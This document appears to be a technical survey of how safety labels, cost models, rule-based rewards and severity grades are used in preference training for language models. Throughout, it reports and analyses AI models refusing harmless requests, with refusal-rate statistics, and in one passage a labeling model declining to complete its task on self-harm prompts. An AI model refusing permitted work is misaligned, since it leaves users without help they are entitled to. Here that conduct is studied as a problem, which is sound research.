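Reversing a preference pair makes sense when the annotator judged the responses on helpfulness. For example, an annotator may have preferred clear instructions for a burglary to a refusal. The safety label lets the developer reverse that preference and use the pair as an example of safe behavior, without asking anyone to judge it again.

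To require a larger gap, SafeDPO subtracts a margin $\Delta$ inside the loss. If $g$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, the loss for a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma(g - \Delta)$$

Without a margin, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 2, the same gap gives a loss of 1.31, so training keeps separating the two answers well after it would otherwise have slowed. *BSO* (2026) points out that the margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the objective that SafeDPO is designed to solve.

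Sorting pairs in this way doesn't prevent needless refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF data. DPO, which ignores the safety labels, and SafeDPO, which uses them, both made the models much better at resisting harmful requests, but also made them refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers. A third method, which limits how far the gap between two answers can grow, caused few needless refusals but improved safety only slightly.

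Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute part of the problem to a side effect of the DPO loss. The loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. In their runs, DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred answers much less probable, so the models were shifting probability toward text that no annotator had approved.

The researchers' own method, Suan, adds a penalty when either answer's probability moves away from its starting value. It uses no safety labels, yet it gave the best balance of safety, helpfulness and willingness to answer. The researchers tuned Suan's settings but ran the other methods with published defaults, so some of its lead may come from tuning.

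### A safety term in the reward model

Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model would have had to learn both which answer is better and which prompts are adversarial. About 90% of the safety model's training data concerned safety, and the other 10% concerned helpfulness. The helpfulness data was especially useful for ranking two safe answers. The safety data included Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which Chehbouni and colleagues later found that many of the preferred replies were harmful.

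They also added a term to the safety model's ranking loss that trained it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. On Meta's safety test set, the effect was as follows:

| Measure | Ranking loss only | With the safety term |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, safe answer preferred to unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Correct choice, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct choice, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Correct choice, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
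| Unsafe answers with a score below zero | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The term barely changed how well the model ranked answers, but it put many more unsafe answers below zero. The ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the zero point in the first column is partly arbitrary. Subtracting a constant from every score would also have put more unsafe answers below zero, along with more safe ones. The comparison doesn't include the number of safe answers below zero, so it can't show how much of the 17-point gain comes from better detection of unsafe answers and how much from lower scores overall.

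Even a shift is useful if the developer wants to apply a threshold, as Meta did in reinforcement learning. With the safety score $R_s$ converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. On the test set, 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The tags on prompts were a second line of defense.

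The helpfulness score did not count for tagged prompts. Suppose someone had tagged the question about which cleaning products not to mix. A refusal and a clear warning are both safe answers, so the warning would earn a higher reward only if the safety model scored it higher. This is one way a safety label can encourage needless refusals.

Llama 2 is now mainly of historical interest as a chatbot, but later methods still score helpfulness and safety separately, as it did, and SafeDPO still ranks safe answers above unsafe ones. Several of these methods replace Llama 2's switch between the two scores with formulas that weigh both.

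### A separate cost model

A few months after Llama 2, Dai and colleagues at Peking University published a method that gives the safety label a more central role. Annotators first marked each answer safe or unsafe, using the 14 BeaverTails categories as a checklist. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, detailed advice ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

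The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. For a pair in which annotators judged $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, the loss is

$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $s$ is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The ranking term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The other two terms are small when harmful answers have positive costs and harmless answers have negative ones.

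Suppose the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of 0.5 and a harmless one 0.2. The order is right, and the ranking loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.3)$, or 0.55. The sign term for the harmful answer is $-\ln \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.47. The harmless answer should have a negative cost, so its sign term is larger, at $-\ln \sigma(-0.2)$, or 0.80. If training lowers its cost to −0.2, this term falls to 0.60, and the ranking loss falls to 0.40 because the gap between the two costs has grown to 0.7.

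With the ranking term alone, costs of 10.5 and 10.2 would work just as well, because the term only compares costs. The safety label sets the zero point. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labeling an answer harmful means judging it more harmful than this imaginary one, so each record contains three comparisons instead of one.

The zero point makes it possible to state safety as a limit. Ideally, the language model would earn as much reward as possible while every answer had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

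$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

$\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, and the constant $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. To solve the problem, they turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big]$$

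Training alternates between updating the language model and updating $\lambda$, which grows when the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more harm counts relative to helpfulness.

For example, suppose a harmful answer has reward 3 and cost 1, and a harmless one has reward 1.5 and cost −0.5. With $\lambda = 0.2$, subtracting the weighted cost gives 2.8 for the harmful answer and 1.6 for the harmless one, so training favors the harmful answer. With $\lambda = 2$, the values are 1 and 2.5, and training favors the harmless one. The two values are equal at $\lambda = 1$, and training favors the harmless answer for any larger $\lambda$.

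Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training. After three rounds of training, annotators judged 2.45% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. They also found the final model more helpful than the original. Each round used new prompts and annotations, so the drop reflects the whole process and not just the effect of the label.

The team ran several comparisons on the first round that tell more about individual parts:

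- **One overall verdict.** Annotators compared the same answers again, this time with a single preference, and the team trained on the result with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate judgments. Annotators also agreed on only 61.65% of the overall verdicts, against 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are about 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33.
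- **A fixed weight.** The team replaced the adjustable $\lambda$ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the other's expense, and even the best weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable one.
- **A classifier alone.** Using the output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, without the harmlessness rankings, was much less effective at reducing harm.

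The fixed-weight runs come closest to a test of the zero point. With a fixed weight, adding a constant to every cost changes every answer's score equally, so the position of zero has no effect. An adjustable weight relies on the zero point to determine when the model is safe enough. The classifier's poor result suggests that the label isn't enough on its own, and that rankings help the cost model distinguish degrees of harm among answers with the same label. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on a single small model, so the size of the differences may not carry over to other models.

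A limit on the average cost also allows occasional answers that are very harmful. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies the constraint when $d$ is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a test that gives one at a chosen confidence level. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps separate reward and cost models but applies the trade-off between them while the language model generates text, without retraining it.

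### Separate judgments or one verdict

PKU-SafeRLHF compares separate and merged judgments on a larger scale. Ji and colleagues collected both kinds for the same answers and used them to train three small models built on successive generations of Llama. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting version. The last column gives results for training on separate judgments from the older BeaverTails dataset.

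| Model and measure | PKU-SafeRLHF, one verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate | BeaverTails, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1, harmlessness | 86.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Alpaca2, harmlessness | 88.6% | 94.0% | 63.8% |
| Alpaca3, harmlessness | 86.8% | 92.5% | 77.1% |
| Alpaca1, helpfulness | 81.4% | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| Alpaca2, helpfulness | 84.3% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| Alpaca3, helpfulness | 82.5% | 87.8% | 74.9% |

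Separate judgments gave better results on both measures for all three models, although harmlessness on Alpaca1 improved by only 0.4 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety label, because the training method and the preferences also changed. The single judgments were used in ordinary RLHF, while the separate ones were used in Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model and an adjustable penalty. Annotators who judge two qualities separately also give different preferences from those who weigh them together.

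The table gives even less information about the 19 categories, because the cost model received only a sign marking each answer as safe or unsafe. An unsafe answer about insider trading and an unsafe one about murder differed in its training data only in their text and their place in the rankings. Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train their moderation classifier, which is separate from the language model.

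The newer data may also have mattered more than separating the judgments. Models trained on single verdicts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the newer dataset, did better on every measure than those trained on separate judgments from BeaverTails. PKU-SafeRLHF had clearer answers and a more careful annotation process, but its prompts and categories were also different.

The safety label did at least give the cost model's score a sensible zero point. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to grade the safety of various answers, with 3 or below counting as unsafe. The score crossed zero between grades 3 and 4.

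A 2026 paper, *Helpful or Safe?*, examines what developers lose when a dataset has only one verdict for each pair of answers. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, originally scored answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, but many developers train on a simplified version that records only a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers rescored 500 of these pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the recorded choice in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a model trained on BeaverTails safety data matched it in only 45.2%.

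The safety scorer rated the rejected answer safer in 274 of the 500 pairs, compared with about 250 expected if its ratings were unrelated to the recorded choices. The difference is statistically significant but small, and on harmless questions the ratings may reflect features that have little to do with danger. Still, a developer who has only the single verdict can't tell which choices favored helpfulness over safety, or train a model to make that trade-off differently.

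Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that if all annotators put safety above everything else, a reward model trained on enough of their overall choices will score every safe action sequence above every unsafe one. They tested this mainly on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run at a given speed while staying out of forbidden areas. The learned reward favored safe behavior, but it also favored the majority's preferred speed or direction, which was a problem when the researchers reused it for a new task.

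The condition often fails for language models. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labeled InstructGPT's training data. Even when the condition holds, the ranking places safe answers above unsafe ones but does not mark the boundary between them.

### Categories and severity levels in training

The category is useful when different harms need different kinds of answer. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had annotators sort risky prompts by category and wrote an answer template for each category. When a user asked for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was fake, the team used the misinformation template to prompt the model to refute the claim, give evidence and point to reliable sources. They then removed the template and trained the model on the resulting answer, so that it would learn to answer this way from the user's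 request alone.

Templates chosen by category raised safety scores more than a general instruction to be responsible did. They also made some answers that were already good vaguer, so the team kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. *SHARD* similarly uses guidelines that a language model generates from the name of the category, so a developer can add a category by naming it, without collecting new labeled examples.

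OpenAI has published the most detailed account of severity in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5. Each risky prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own written policy. A model grades how well the answer follows that policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between. The reward multiplies this safety score $s$ by a helpfulness score $h$:

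$$r = h \cdot s$$

In an invented example, detailed instructions for a crime score $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a lawful alternative scores $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, so its reward is 0.5. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, a very helpful answer could make up for a serious violation. Under Llama 2's rule, helpfulness would not have counted on a tagged prompt.

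PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels mostly reflect the event being discussed. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing depends instead on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so it allows a general overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions for stealing a car.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One was taught when to refuse, and the other was trained with the new method. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five people judged both versions' answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. The new version also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. The raters found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

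Helpfulness, as scored by an automated grader, rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. The gain on harmless prompts was small but statistically significant, and is better evidence that the method reduces needless refusals. Safety got slightly worse on malicious prompts about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

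The two versions differed in both their example answers and their reward, so the experiment can't show how much the severity grades contributed. Giving credit for safe alternatives may account for much of the gain in helpfulness. The grades also came from a model, so the result doesn't show that annotators' own severity ratings would work as well.

Automated labels can be enough to train small models for safety. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the safety training from four models with one to two billion parameters. They repeatedly generated attacks that exploited each model's weaknesses, had other models score the answers for safety and helpfulness, and trained on the scored pairs. On attack prompts, the resulting models were 17.1% safer than models trained with the same algorithm on about 70,000 human-labeled pairs from Peking University,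 and they needed as little as one-eleventh of the data. The advantage may come from the prompts rather than the labels, because the attacks were tailored to each model while the human-labeled prompts were fixed.

Other recent work uses labels on prompts to prevent needless refusals. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. A reward model scores each answer for safety, usefulness and honesty. The reward formula prioritizes safety on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones it takes a minimum so that a high safety score can't compensate for a useless answer. For example, a needless refusal might score 1.0 for safety, 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for usefulness, which gives an average of 0.67 but a minimum of 0.1. The method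 also penalizes drift from the original model only on harmless prompts, which leaves the model freer to change how it responds to harmful ones.

This requires a label for what the user wants, which a list of topics doesn't provide. A developer who treated the cleaning-products question as harmful because of its topic would lose this protection against a needless refusal.

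## Deriving the preference from labels and written rules

To decide which of two answers is safer, an annotator must judge what the user is asking for, whether a model should help with it, and what each answer provides. A preference pair records only the conclusion. Developers can instead record the smaller judgments and use written rules to compute the preference from them. For the question about cleaning products, the annotator would record that it concerns chemicals, that it doesn't ask how to make anything, and that answer A is a refusal. The rules would then determine which answer is preferred.

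### Judging one rule at a time

DeepMind moved toward this approach in September 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot that uses web searches to answer factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave it 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). In one task, annotators chose the best of several replies. In a separate task, they received a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded.

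The researchers trained a classifier on the second set of judgments. It reads a conversation and the text of a rule, then estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. In reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, along with simple checks on format and length. The rule scores lowered the reward for replies that people liked but that broke a rule. When annotators tried to make the final version break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

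Glaese and colleagues also tested whether narrow rules give better labels than a broad one. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make an earlier version of the chatbot misbehave. Two people checked each conversation against the specific harm rules and against one general rule about harmful statements. They agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule (an alpha of 0.53) than on whether it had broken the general one (0.37).

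Narrow rules also reduced the number of labels needed for training. A classifier given the rules scored 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that learned only "safe" or "unsafe" from the same data scored 0.77. With half the data, the classifier given the rules still scored 0.81. Needing fewer labels is valuable because someone has to spend time with offensive material to produce each one.

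However, at least 19 of the 566 conversations in which people probed the general rule contained a harm that no specific rule covered. But people who probed the general rule rarely asked for financial advice, although their instructions listed it as an example. A developer who wants both wide coverage and enough examples of each harm probably needs people to probe both the general rule and the specific ones.

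Sparrow improved little or not at all on several rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data on some of these to protect annotators' well-being. Many of the annotators who chose the best replies had also never worked on the rule task, so they may have rewarded replies that broke a rule. Rules about single replies also can't be used to detect a pattern across many of them. On one test of gender stereotypes, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means an even balance and 1 means always favoring the stereotype.

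### From human raters to a grading model

OpenAI went further in November 2024 and replaced most of the human safety judgments with a language model's. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that human safety data is slow and expensive to collect and goes out of date when the policy changes. A detailed policy is also hard to convey to annotators, who fill any gaps with their own judgment. In one experiment, some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Correcting a preference like this often requires relabeling the data.

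One method starts with a policy that assigns each prompt a type of response: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or a full answer. A grader language model then estimates the probability that each of a set of narrow statements about the answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. Written rules rank the combinations of these statements. For a request the model should refuse, for instance, a short apology with a plain refusal ranks above a refusal with a lecture, which ranks above compliance.

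The grader's estimates enter training as an addition to the ordinary reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is mostly the probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the team had a language model write good and bad answers to about 6,700 prompts, ranked them by the rules, and minimized this loss for each pair in which $y_w$ ranks above $y_l$:

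$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_l) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_w)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and a reward model trained only on helpfulness scores the instructions 2.0, a plain refusal 0.5 and a refusal with a lecture 0.6. Let the weights be +2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −2 for complying. If the grader is certain about each statement, adding the weights to the scores gives 2.5 for the plain refusal, 1.1 for the refusal with a lecture and 0 for the instructions. The order is now right, and each gap is more than 1.

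Researchers still labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy on these answers rose from 44% with the smallest model they tried to 94% with the largest, so the method depends heavily on a capable grader.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which version had written them:

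| Training data | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety preferences | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance as measured by F1, which here combines the two percentages, but human preferences gave the safest model. It was also the safest on 790 unsafe prompts from real chat logs, where an automated check found 99.8% of its answers free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules. A developer who cares much more about harmful answers than about needless refusals might still choose the human data.

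Part of the difference in refusals comes from how the team assembled the human data. The first model trained on it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Annotators had rated four answers to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a low-rated refusal among their answers. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added bad refusals by hand before the comparison above, and a better-balanced dataset might have narrowed the gap further. Rules avoid this problem because they apply to whatever the model writes during training, so refusing a harmless request lowers the reward even if no one anticipated that refusal.

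OpenAI followed this work with deliberative alignment in December 2024 and the safe-completion training of Yuan and colleagues in 2025. Other groups published related methods in 2025, including QA-LIGN, which splits the reward into separate checks for each principle, and a method that selects the safety rules on which two answers differ most. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, object that in OpenAI's three methods a language model still decides whether an answer satisfies a rule, and that this decision is hard to inspect.

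### Eight rules and ten recorded facts

Their own method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, dates from October 2026. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, still reads the text, but it records only narrow facts, and fixed rules do the rest. For each prompt it chooses one of ten topic categories and answers five yes-or-no questions:

- Does the user explicitly frame the request as study or research?
- Is it about a specific historical event, era or person?
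- Is it for a work of fiction?
- Does it ask how to do or make something?
- Does it ask for ordered steps?

The model records whether each answer is mainly a refusal, whether it gives useful information, whether it contains warnings, and whether it points to help such as a crisis line. The rules never use the warnings field.

Eight of the ten topics count as sensitive, among them chemistry and biology, self-harm, and violence. The other two are "benign" and "out of scope". The eight rules give each answer one of five verdicts, ranked from 4 (best) to 0:

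| Prompt | Answer | Verdict and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Useful information | Helpful compliance, 4 |
| Benign topic | Refusal | Unjustified refusal, 1 |
| Sensitive topic framed as study, history or fiction, with no request for a method or steps | Useful information | Helpful compliance, 4 |
| Sensitive topic framed as study, history or fiction, with no request for a method or steps | Refusal | Unjustified refusal, 1 |
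| Sensitive topic with a request for a method or steps | Useful information | Harmful compliance, 0 |
| Sensitive topic with a request for a method or steps | Refusal | Justified refusal, 3 |
| Self-harm, except where the framing excuses the request | Refusal that points to help | Justified refusal, 3 |
| Any topic | Neither a refusal nor useful information | Partial compliance, 2 |

The higher-ranked answer becomes the preferred one. If the ranks are equal, or no rule applies to one of the answers, the pair gets no label and is not used for training.

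In the cleaning-products record, a user asks which products must never be mixed, answer A refuses, and answer B gives a clear warning. The labeling instructions classify a prompt by its subject even when the request is harmless, so the topic is chemistry and biology. The user doesn't mention a class or a research project, and an informational tone isn't enough to count as study. Nor does the user ask how to make anything. With every fact recorded correctly, no rule applies to either answer. Changing a single fact gives these results:

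| Change to the record | Answer A (refusal) | Answer B (warning) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No verdict | No verdict | None |
| Topic recorded as benign | Unjustified refusal, 1 | Helpful compliance, 4 | B |
| Study framing recorded as "yes" | Unjustified refusal, 1 | Helpful compliance, 4 | B |
| Request for a method recorded as "yes" | Justified refusal, 3 | Harmful compliance, 0 | A |

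The correct record yields no preference, while two of the mistakes happen to produce the right one. If the user had written "I'm teaching a class on home safety", the study framing would be correct and B would be preferred. Misreading the question as a request for steps would then reverse the label and teach the model to refuse.

### How often the facts are right

To find out how common such mistakes are, Lyu and Rahmani had six people label 200 prompts and compared the language model's entries with the people's most common answer. The table leaves out prompts on which the model's output was unusable or the people's vote was tied.

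| Fact about the prompt | Match with people | Kappa, model and people | Kappa among the six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Study or research framing | 78.5% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Historical framing | 96.9% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fictional framing | 100% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Asks for a method | 93.7% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Asks for steps | 76.4% | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The last column uses a version of kappa for several raters, so it isn't directly comparable with the column before it. The topic score also slightly understates the model's performance, because people chose from only four topics. In 30 of the 40 mismatches, the model chose a topic that wasn't on their list.

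Most of the model's errors on study framing and steps go in one direction. The model recorded 73 requests for steps, including all 30 that people saw. This error may change few labels. When the researchers switched "asks for steps" from yes to no across the training data, only 2 of 109 labels reversed, because the model had usually recorded a request for a method as well. People agreed poorly with each other about study framing, which suggests that the definition is unclear. People did not check the four facts about the answers, so the reliability of those facts is unknown.

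The model produced valid output for 192 of the 200 prompts. All eight failures came from the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. In these cases, the model declined and encouraged the writer to seek help instead of filling in the fields. This would be a reasonable reply to a person in crisis, but it left more than a third of the self-harm prompts without a label.

The training labels also depend on which language model supplies the facts about the prompts. When two other models supplied them, 46 and 40 of the 465 labels reversed.

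### What training on these labels did

Lyu and Rahmani used the 465 labeled pairs to train Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, with DPO. They repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that look unsafe | 45.19% | 40.82% |
| Refusals on 655 toxic prompts | 86.11% | 84.98% |

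The trained model refused about 58 fewer harmless prompts and about 7 fewer toxic ones. A small drop in both is expected, since about 80% of the pairs in the data preferred a helpful answer to an unjustified refusal. The refusal counts are based on a search for refusal phrases in the first 400 characters of each answer, so they don't measure whether the additional answers to toxic prompts were harmful or offered a safe alternative.

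A more informative comparison is with a more ordinary method, in which the researchers gave the same Llama model the rules in plain English and asked it to judge each answer directly. The two methods disagreed on 93 of the 443 pairs where both gave a preference. Training on the direct verdicts left refusals of harmless prompts at 45.6%, about where they had started, while training on the computed labels reduced them to 40.5%. Refusals of toxic prompts were nearly the same, at 84.8% and 85.0%. However, the rule-based method had selected the pairs, and the researchers tried only one trained model, so this doesn't show that the rule-based method is better than direct judgment in general.

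Some of the benefit may come from reading the prompt separately from the answers. In an earlier version, the language model read the prompt again with each answer, and in 291 of 481 pairs it recorded different facts about the same prompt. With labels from that version, refusals of harmless prompts were about three points higher. The newer version also used different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the prompt separately.

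### When a safety reason overrides the preference

A preference can also be derived from annotators' own reasons. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) proposed such a method and tested it on simulated car racing, not on language models. Annotators watched two short clips and said whether each was safe. If only one was, it automatically became the preferred clip, and annotators were not asked which they liked better. In a harder version with several hazards, annotators chose a clip and named the most severe problem, such as a collision or driving on the grass. That problem alone determined how strongly the label favored the chosen clip.

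The strength enters the Bradley-Terry loss as a target $\mu$ for the predicted probability $p$ that the first clip is better:

$$L = -\mu \log p - (1-\mu)\log(1-p)$$

In the main runs of the simpler version, when both clips were safe and the first was preferred, the target was 0.75, so the loss is lowest when the first clip scores about 1.1 higher than the second. When only the first clip was safe, the target was 1, so training keeps widening the gap between their scores. The reward model therefore learns to separate safe from unsafe driving more sharply than good from mediocre driving.

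The resulting cars left the road less often than cars trained on plain preferences, but they also covered less track. Annotators needed about 7.9 seconds per comparison, up from 7.4. The method still worked well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the choices between two safe clips, but it collapsed once about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, because safety answers take priority even when they are mistaken. Such mistakes were rare in this study. Excluding comparisons that either annotator skipped, a second annotator disagreed with the first on about 2% of comparisons that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. Mistakes may be more common with text, because people often disagree about whether a text is harmful, whereas a car on the grass is easy to see.

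### Checking and changing the policy

If a developer disagrees with an ordinary preference label, they can ask another annotator, but they can't see where the first one went wrong. If the facts behind the label are recorded, they can find out whether the problem is the topic, the reading of the request, the rule or the ranking. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 labels from the stored records without calling a language model. They also used a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, to confirm that no two rules can give different verdicts on the same answer. They have not tested whether reviewers find more mistakes with these records.

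Stored facts also make the policy easier to change. Suppose a developer wants the cleaning-products pair to yield a preference. They add two rules for prompts on sensitive topics that have no special framing and don't ask for a method or steps. One rule labels useful information as helpful compliance, and the other labels a refusal as unjustified. The solver would report a conflict, because a refusal that gives someone in distress a crisis line would now be both justified and unjustified. The developer could limit the new rules to chemistry and biology and recompute every label. The cleaning-products pair would then favor B. With ordinary preferences, people would have to review the affected pairs again. The language model would need retraining in either case.

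A solver can detect contradictions in the rules, but not bad policy. If the developer had extended the new rules to hate speech, they would probably cover a request to write insults about an ethnic group, since it doesn't ask how to do anything. Writing the insults would then rank highest, and the solver would detect no contradiction. Someone has to examine what the rules reward, and it matters who writes them. Glaese and colleagues consulted legal and other experts but wanted users and affected groups to have a say in future, and some later projects have had members of the public write rubrics.

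Recomputing also works only with recorded facts. If the new policy depends on whether the user wants to prevent an accident or cause one, every prompt needs a new label. The annotator's rationale in the cleaning-products record contains this fact, but only as free text, which these rules can't use.

### Gaps, errors and lost detail

Of the 5,120 possible combinations of facts in Symbolic Preference Labeling, 476 have no rule. Only 5 of the 481 candidate pairs lost their label for this reason, but the researchers had chosen all 481 from pairs that already had a label under the earlier version, so the share in ordinary data could be much higher. A missing label is arguably better than a guess, and a developer can send unlabeled pairs to human annotators if someone notices which pairs they are. These pairs would include plain safety questions about dangerous subjects and harmful prompts about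 self-harm, and a model needs good examples of both.

Wrong facts can affect any method, since people who give an overall preference can also misread a prompt. When the facts are recorded, a developer can at least measure the errors and correct them one field at a time. But a single wrong entry about a prompt affects every answer to it, and a language model that misreads one kind of request will usually misread it the same way each time. A developer therefore has to check samples of each field against human labels, including the facts about answers that Lyu and Rahmani left unchecked.

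The loss of detail is harder to fix. Suppose a user asks how to make a toxic gas, and the model explains the danger and suggests a safe experiment instead. Under the rules, this answer counts as harmful compliance because it isn't mainly a refusal and contains useful information. It therefore ranks below a bare refusal, even though safe-completion training is meant to reward such answers. A developer could add a field for whether the answer contains dangerous detail, but that is close to the broad judgment about harm that the narrow facts were meant to replace. More fields also mean more work for annotators. Glaese and colleagues asked them to check at most five rules per conversation because people can't keep many more in mind.

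Developers can avoid some of this loss by using rules only for what is easy to check. Mu and colleagues suggest leaving qualities such as the coherence of an essay to human preferences, and their system divides the work similarly. On harmless prompts, the rules penalize needless refusals, while a reward model trained on human preferences helps score the quality of the answers.

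## Confidence and preference-strength ratings

Many developers ask annotators to grade how strongly they prefer an answer, since an ordinary preference pair doesn't show how close the choice was. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators marked the preferred answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". MultiPref is a public dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Annotators could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better, and they rated their confidence separately.

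Llama 2's lowest preference rating combines strength with confidence. Annotators give it both when they are certain that the difference is trivial and when they can't tell which answer is better. The developer can't separate these cases afterward, even though the first label is sound and the second is close to a guess.

### From a rating to a loss

The simplest way to use a rating is as a filter. The developer drops pairs below some grade and trains on the rest with the ordinary loss. The rating can also enter the loss itself, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual ways to do this. In the formulas below, $g$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score.

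| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $-\log \sigma(g)$ |
| Soft label | $-p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-g)$ |
| Margin | $-\log \sigma(g - m)$ |
| Weight | $-m \log \sigma(g)$ |

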